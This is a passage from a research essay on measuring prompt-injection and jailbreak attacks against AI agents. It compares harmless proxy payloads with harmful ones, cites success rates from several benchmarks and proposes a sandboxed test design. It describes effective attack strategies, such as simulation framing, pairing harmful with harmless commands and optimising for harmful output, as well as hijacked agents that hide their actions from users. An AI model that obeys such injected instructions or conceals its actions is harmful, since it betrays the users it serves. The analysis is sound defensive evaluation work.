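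A more serious limitation is that breaking a usage policy is different from harming the user. Email assistants routinely forward messages, and a request to do so need not resemble fraud or violence, so an injection that asks for it might succeed about as often as a harmless one. Chen and colleagues labelled the risk of each of the 38,675 injections in the BrowseSafe++ benchmark, most of which they found on live websites, and put only 438 in the category of harmful or illegal content. Detectors helped select the injections, so the share may be off, but few real attackers seem to ask for the kind of text that models learn to refuse. The fourfold drop may therefore not apply to most real attacks.

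### When a harmless goal is the harder one

A harmful request can fit an agent's task much better than a request to print "Hacked!" in the middle of a mail summary. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the organisers chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. For example, an attacker might tell an agent that is checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its report. The action itself doesn't look out of place, because sorting messages is part of the agent's job.

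There is indirect evidence that an attack is more likely to succeed when the injected task resembles the user's own. Geng and colleagues found that defences often fail in this case. Cui and colleagues found that open-ended applications followed injections more readily than narrow ones. On Llama 3, the average ASR was 63.24% against a companion chatbot that can talk about anything, and 5.95% against a spam filter that may only answer "spam" or "not spam". They suggest that an open-ended application can mistake the injected task for a further request from the user. But none of these studies compared an odd harmless request with a plausible harmful one while holding the attack structure fixed. Dziemian and colleagues leave to future work the question of how closely the harmful action should match the user's task.

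An attacker trained on a harmless goal may also fail to find structures that suit real ones. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the strategies competitors used against agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. The three most successful strategies mostly differed between these settings, and the only one on more than one list was to put a harmful command alongside a harmless one. An attacker model whose payload is a single printed word has no harmful command to pair with a harmless one, so it would have little chance of finding that strategy.

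Some attack structures carry over between harmful goals. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks with nearly the same text, all presenting the conversation as a simulation. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. The group contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the same text failed in those scenarios or the other 20. But it shows that an attack structure can work with many payloads, and the harmless-goal method depends on this.

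### Changing an answer and taking an action

Chen and colleagues separated two kinds of goal when they ran their adaptive attacker on BrowseSafe++. An answer-only goal, such as printing a word, requires changing only the agent's reply, while a state-changing goal requires changing something in the application, for example by forwarding mail.

| Target | Answer-only goals achieved | State-changing goals achieved |
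|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% |

The figures for Sonnet 5 are consistent with 284 successes on 700 answer-only goals and 23 on 291 state-changing ones. An evaluator who used only answer-only goals would overstate by a factor of five how often an attacker could make Sonnet 5 act. For Kimi K2, the same estimate would be almost exactly right. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 are 16 points apart on answer-only goals and 63 points apart on state-changing ones, so a test with only answer-only goals can hide most of the difference between a fairly resistant agent and a very weak one.

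The same thing happened with a defence. When Chen and colleagues put their small detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell by about 7 points on answer-only goals, to 91.29%, and by about 15 points on state-changing goals, to 66.67%.

Either column could include both harmless and harmful goals. An answer that gives the user a false bank number could cost them a lot of money, and a state-changing goal could be as trivial as saving a note. The tasks also differ between the columns. State-changing goals may be harder because they take more steps, because models are more careful before they act, or because the requests look more suspicious. Chen and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

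As in Wang's tests, hijacked agents often finished the user's task too. The agent with the detector did so in 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on it.

### ECHO and the choice of what to optimise

The clearest evidence that a proxy can limit an attacker comes from jailbreaks. Many automated jailbreaks search for wording that makes the model likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". Agreement is easy to score, but a reply can begin this way and still contain nothing useful. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this score with one for how harmful the whole reply is.

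Wu and colleagues' search makes small changes to the wording of a harmful request, sends each version to the target, scores the result and keeps the best versions. To find out how much the choice of score mattered, they ran the search with four different scores, using 100 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They graded the results with HarmBench's classifier, which checks whether the model carried out the harmful request, and StrongREJECT, which rates how usable the harmful answer is, from 0 to 1.

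| What the search tried to increase | HarmBench success | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| A random number | 1% | 0.062 |
| Words from the request that appear in the reply | 2% | 0.099 |
| Likelihood of an agreeable opening | 8% | 0.253 |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 59% | 0.793 |

The formula for the compliance score shows part of the problem. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in "Sure, here is", the score is

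σ(ℓ + 5)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 50%, the score is already 0.99. Further improvement can hardly raise it, although the rest of the reply could be anything from an evasion to a full answer. The search can't tell which wording would produce which.

An evaluator using the compliance score would have concluded that this search rarely gets harmful help from the model, but the same search succeeded about seven times as often when it aimed for harm. A low success rate from an attacker trained on a proxy can therefore mean that the attacker was trained for the wrong task.

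Some of the harmfulness score's advantage in this comparison may come from fitting the graders' judgments, because it measures something close to what the final graders measure. The score comes from a small model that Wu and colleagues trained on three larger models' ratings of 29,744 replies. A human check makes this less worrying. Two people who couldn't see the automatic scores rated 200 replies from two other target models and counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, against 71.0% for HarmBench's classifier. The comparison also used an old, small target model. When the researchers sent their finished prompts to GPT-5.4 without further searching, only 10.0% of requests succeeded.

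Printing a set word differs as a proxy from an agreeable opening because the model completes the whole goal when it prints the word, so the lesson carries over only in part. Still, an attacker rewarded for a printed word gets no practice at making an assistant find the right messages, address them correctly and send them, and its score would not show that this practice is missing.

### Whether the result is any use to the attacker

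Cui and colleagues' judge checked only whether the response was relevant and not a refusal, so a vague or mistaken answer to a harmful request could count as a success. Jailbreak researchers had already run into this problem. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in a paper whose title refers to "empty jailbreaks", attacks that get a model to respond without giving the attacker anything of value.

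A yes-or-no grade can miss differences in how usable harmful replies are. Wu and colleagues' full attack succeeded on 80.38% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 81.54% of requests to Gemma 3 12B, according to HarmBench's classifier, but the mean StrongREJECT scores were 0.857 for Llama and 0.702 for Gemma. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's harmful replies, which tend to have little detail. The classifier tends to count a reply as a success if it starts to engage with the request, while StrongREJECT gives it a lower score if nobody could use it.

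Even StrongREJECT doesn't check whether the answer is correct. Getting around a model's refusals can also make its answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. This is difficult to measure directly, since few evaluators can or should verify instructions for a weapon. Evaluators can instead use another benign proxy. They train a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbreak it and compare its accuracy with that of the original model. A sharp drop in accuracy means that the attack got the model to answer but made its answers worse. However, the loss on mathematics may differ from the loss on chemistry.

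Quality probably matters less for many injections than for jailbreaks. For example, forwarding a message takes one correct tool call, which a program can check exactly. Goals with several stages leave more room for mistakes, so it helps to separate partial from full success, as Chen and colleagues did in another test on their web pages. Their judge recorded whether the agent followed any part of the injection and whether it fully achieved the attacker's goal. It treated a simulated tool call as evidence only that the agent had tried to act.

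### Severity and concealment

Attack success rate counts a stray sentence in a summary the same as a leaked mailbox. Suppose attackers achieve 40 of 100 goals against one assistant, all of them odd sentences, and five of 100 against another, all of them leaks. The second assistant has the lower ASR but may well be more dangerous to use. An evaluator could instead report results by type of action and note whether the user can undo it, since a file moved to the wrong folder is easy to put back but a confidential message can't be unsent. The report could also note whose data the action touches and how far its effects could spread.

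The Arena's criteria are closer to real harm than getting a model to print a word. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the attack needed more than 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the reply gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Seven of the other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

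Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack can sometimes prevent the damage. If the assistant mentions that it marked the contract message as read, the worker can open it before the deadline, but the worker may never look if the summary leaves the message out. Concealment matters less when the harm is immediate, as when the assistant sends the mail to a stranger, although an early warning might still help the user stop the next theft.

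The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 met all the criteria. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the final reply also satisfied the judge in about 53% of those, compared with about 24% for Opus 4.5. A test that ignored concealment would have roughly doubled Gemini's rate and quadrupled Opus's. The threshold of 7 was based on experience in earlier competitions rather than tests on this data, and a different threshold could change these proportions.

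Attacks with a low success rate per attempt can still achieve a wide range of harmful goals. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5% rate doesn't show which 13 they were, which matters to someone deciding what Opus should be allowed to do.

The competition's success rates don't measure damage outside it. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. A stranger who emails an office usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Even that limit depends on which attackers took part. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that an agent may read thousands of outside documents a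 day, so a small chance of success per document could add up if many of them contained attacks.

### "Purple" and "hibiscus"

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, the gap between a reported rate and the quantity the evaluator set out to measure, from the conceptual gap between that quantity and what people care about. They illustrate the difference with their "hibiscus" definition of undesirable behaviour. Searching for "hibiscus" has almost no measurement error, but the conceptual gap is very large, and more trials or a better judge would not narrow it.

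The Purple Problem of Kim and colleagues tests whether a defence can enforce a rule, which requires an exact rule, so it isn't an example of this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues ask a different question, whether a reported rate is informative about safety. A defence could block every "purple" and still forward the worker's mail, so a defence's success on the Purple Problem is no evidence of safety. Failure is more informative, because it shows that the defence can't reliably enforce even a rule that leaves no room for interpretation. Both groups agree that better definitions of harm are needed, and Kim and colleagues call for more work on them because the ones in current benchmarks are so poor.

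How far the failure generalises is disputed. Kim and colleagues' inference from failure on a simple rule to failure on complicated ones is persuasive about a method in general, but a model may enforce one rule much better than another. Their models learned to avoid "purple" from 2,841 training questions, while developers probably put far more effort into teaching models to refuse requests for malware. Cui and colleagues' results fit this, since models that often obeyed harmless injections refused some harmful ones every time. Most of those attacks were fixed in advance, though, so an adaptive attacker might have broken the refusals too.

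For prompt injection, the harmless payload has a better justification than "hibiscus" does. If the rule is that an assistant must never take orders from the text of an email, then printing "Hacked!" because an email contained that instruction breaks the rule. The test therefore measures what it claims to, unless someone presents the result as the rate at which attackers could cause harm. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can also prove that a weakness exists without measuring how common it is.

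### A test that connects the proxy to harm

To find out how well success on harmless goals predicts success on harmful ones, an evaluator can test a small sample of attacks with both kinds of payload. For the email assistant, the test could run in a sandbox with an invented mailbox and a mail server that delivers nothing. Forwarding the messages would then be the same action as in a real attack, but it would harm no one. The evaluator could usefully copy Chen and colleagues, who filled their sandbox with synthetic private data, decided before each attack what would count as success, and reset everything to the same state between attempts.

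The evaluator would take some attack structures that worked with the printed word and some that failed, and run each of them unchanged with three payloads:

- **A set word:** the assistant has to print it.
- **A harmless action:** the assistant has to move an unimportant message to another folder.
- **A harmful action:** the assistant has to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

The harmless action is meant to separate the difficulty of using a tool from the effect of harm, which the BrowseSafe++ comparison could not do. If success drops between the word and the folder, the assistant is probably harder to steer into acting. If it drops between the folder and the forwarded mail, either the model is refusing or another check is catching the harm, probably, and researchers should be able to tell which from the log. Runs without any injection are also necessary because the assistant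 may sometimes forward mail by mistake.

The structures that failed with the word belong in the sample because *f*, the share of them that work with the harmful payload, can't be estimated from successes alone. Suppose 60% of all structures work with the word. The evaluator draws 20 of these and 20 of the failures, and finds that eight of the first group and one of the second make the assistant forward the mail. The estimated harmful success rate is

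0.60 × 8/20 + 0.40 × 1/20 = 26%

with a 95% interval of very roughly 13% to 39%, treating the 60% as exact. Even this small sample would be enough to show that 60% is far too high an estimate of the risk.

Replaying old structures doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by working on the harmful goal from the start. Given the ECHO results, the evaluator should also run a few new searches that reward the attacker only when the assistant forwards the mail. These should run inside the sandbox with the same query budget. If they succeed where every replayed structure failed, the harmless goal trained the attacker badly.

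The resulting conversion applies only to the system and kind of goal tested. The results for Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2 suggest that a factor from one model could be badly wrong for another. Even on a single model, SecAlign roughly doubled the gap between harmless and harmful payloads, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test after a major change to the model or its defences. The aims of real attackers are a sensible guide for choosing the goals. In BrowseSafe++, 43% of injections sought an unauthorised action, 34% tried to disrupt the user's task and 18% tried to extract data.

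A small sample also limits the danger, because each success with a harmful payload is a working attack. One way to handle such material is to publish the test environment but withhold most of the attack text, as Dziemian and colleagues did. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government AI institutes received all the attacks. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but had not transferred to any closed one. Outsiders can ask to have a system evaluated on the rest.

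A sandbox offers much less protection when the harm lies in the text itself. Forwarding mail from an invented mailbox hurts nobody, but working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous when they are produced on a test machine. For such goals, keeping a harmless stand-in is safer, such as an invented secret or a harmless subject that the model has learned to refuse. The last part of the inference, from success on the stand-in to real harm, will then rest on judgement.
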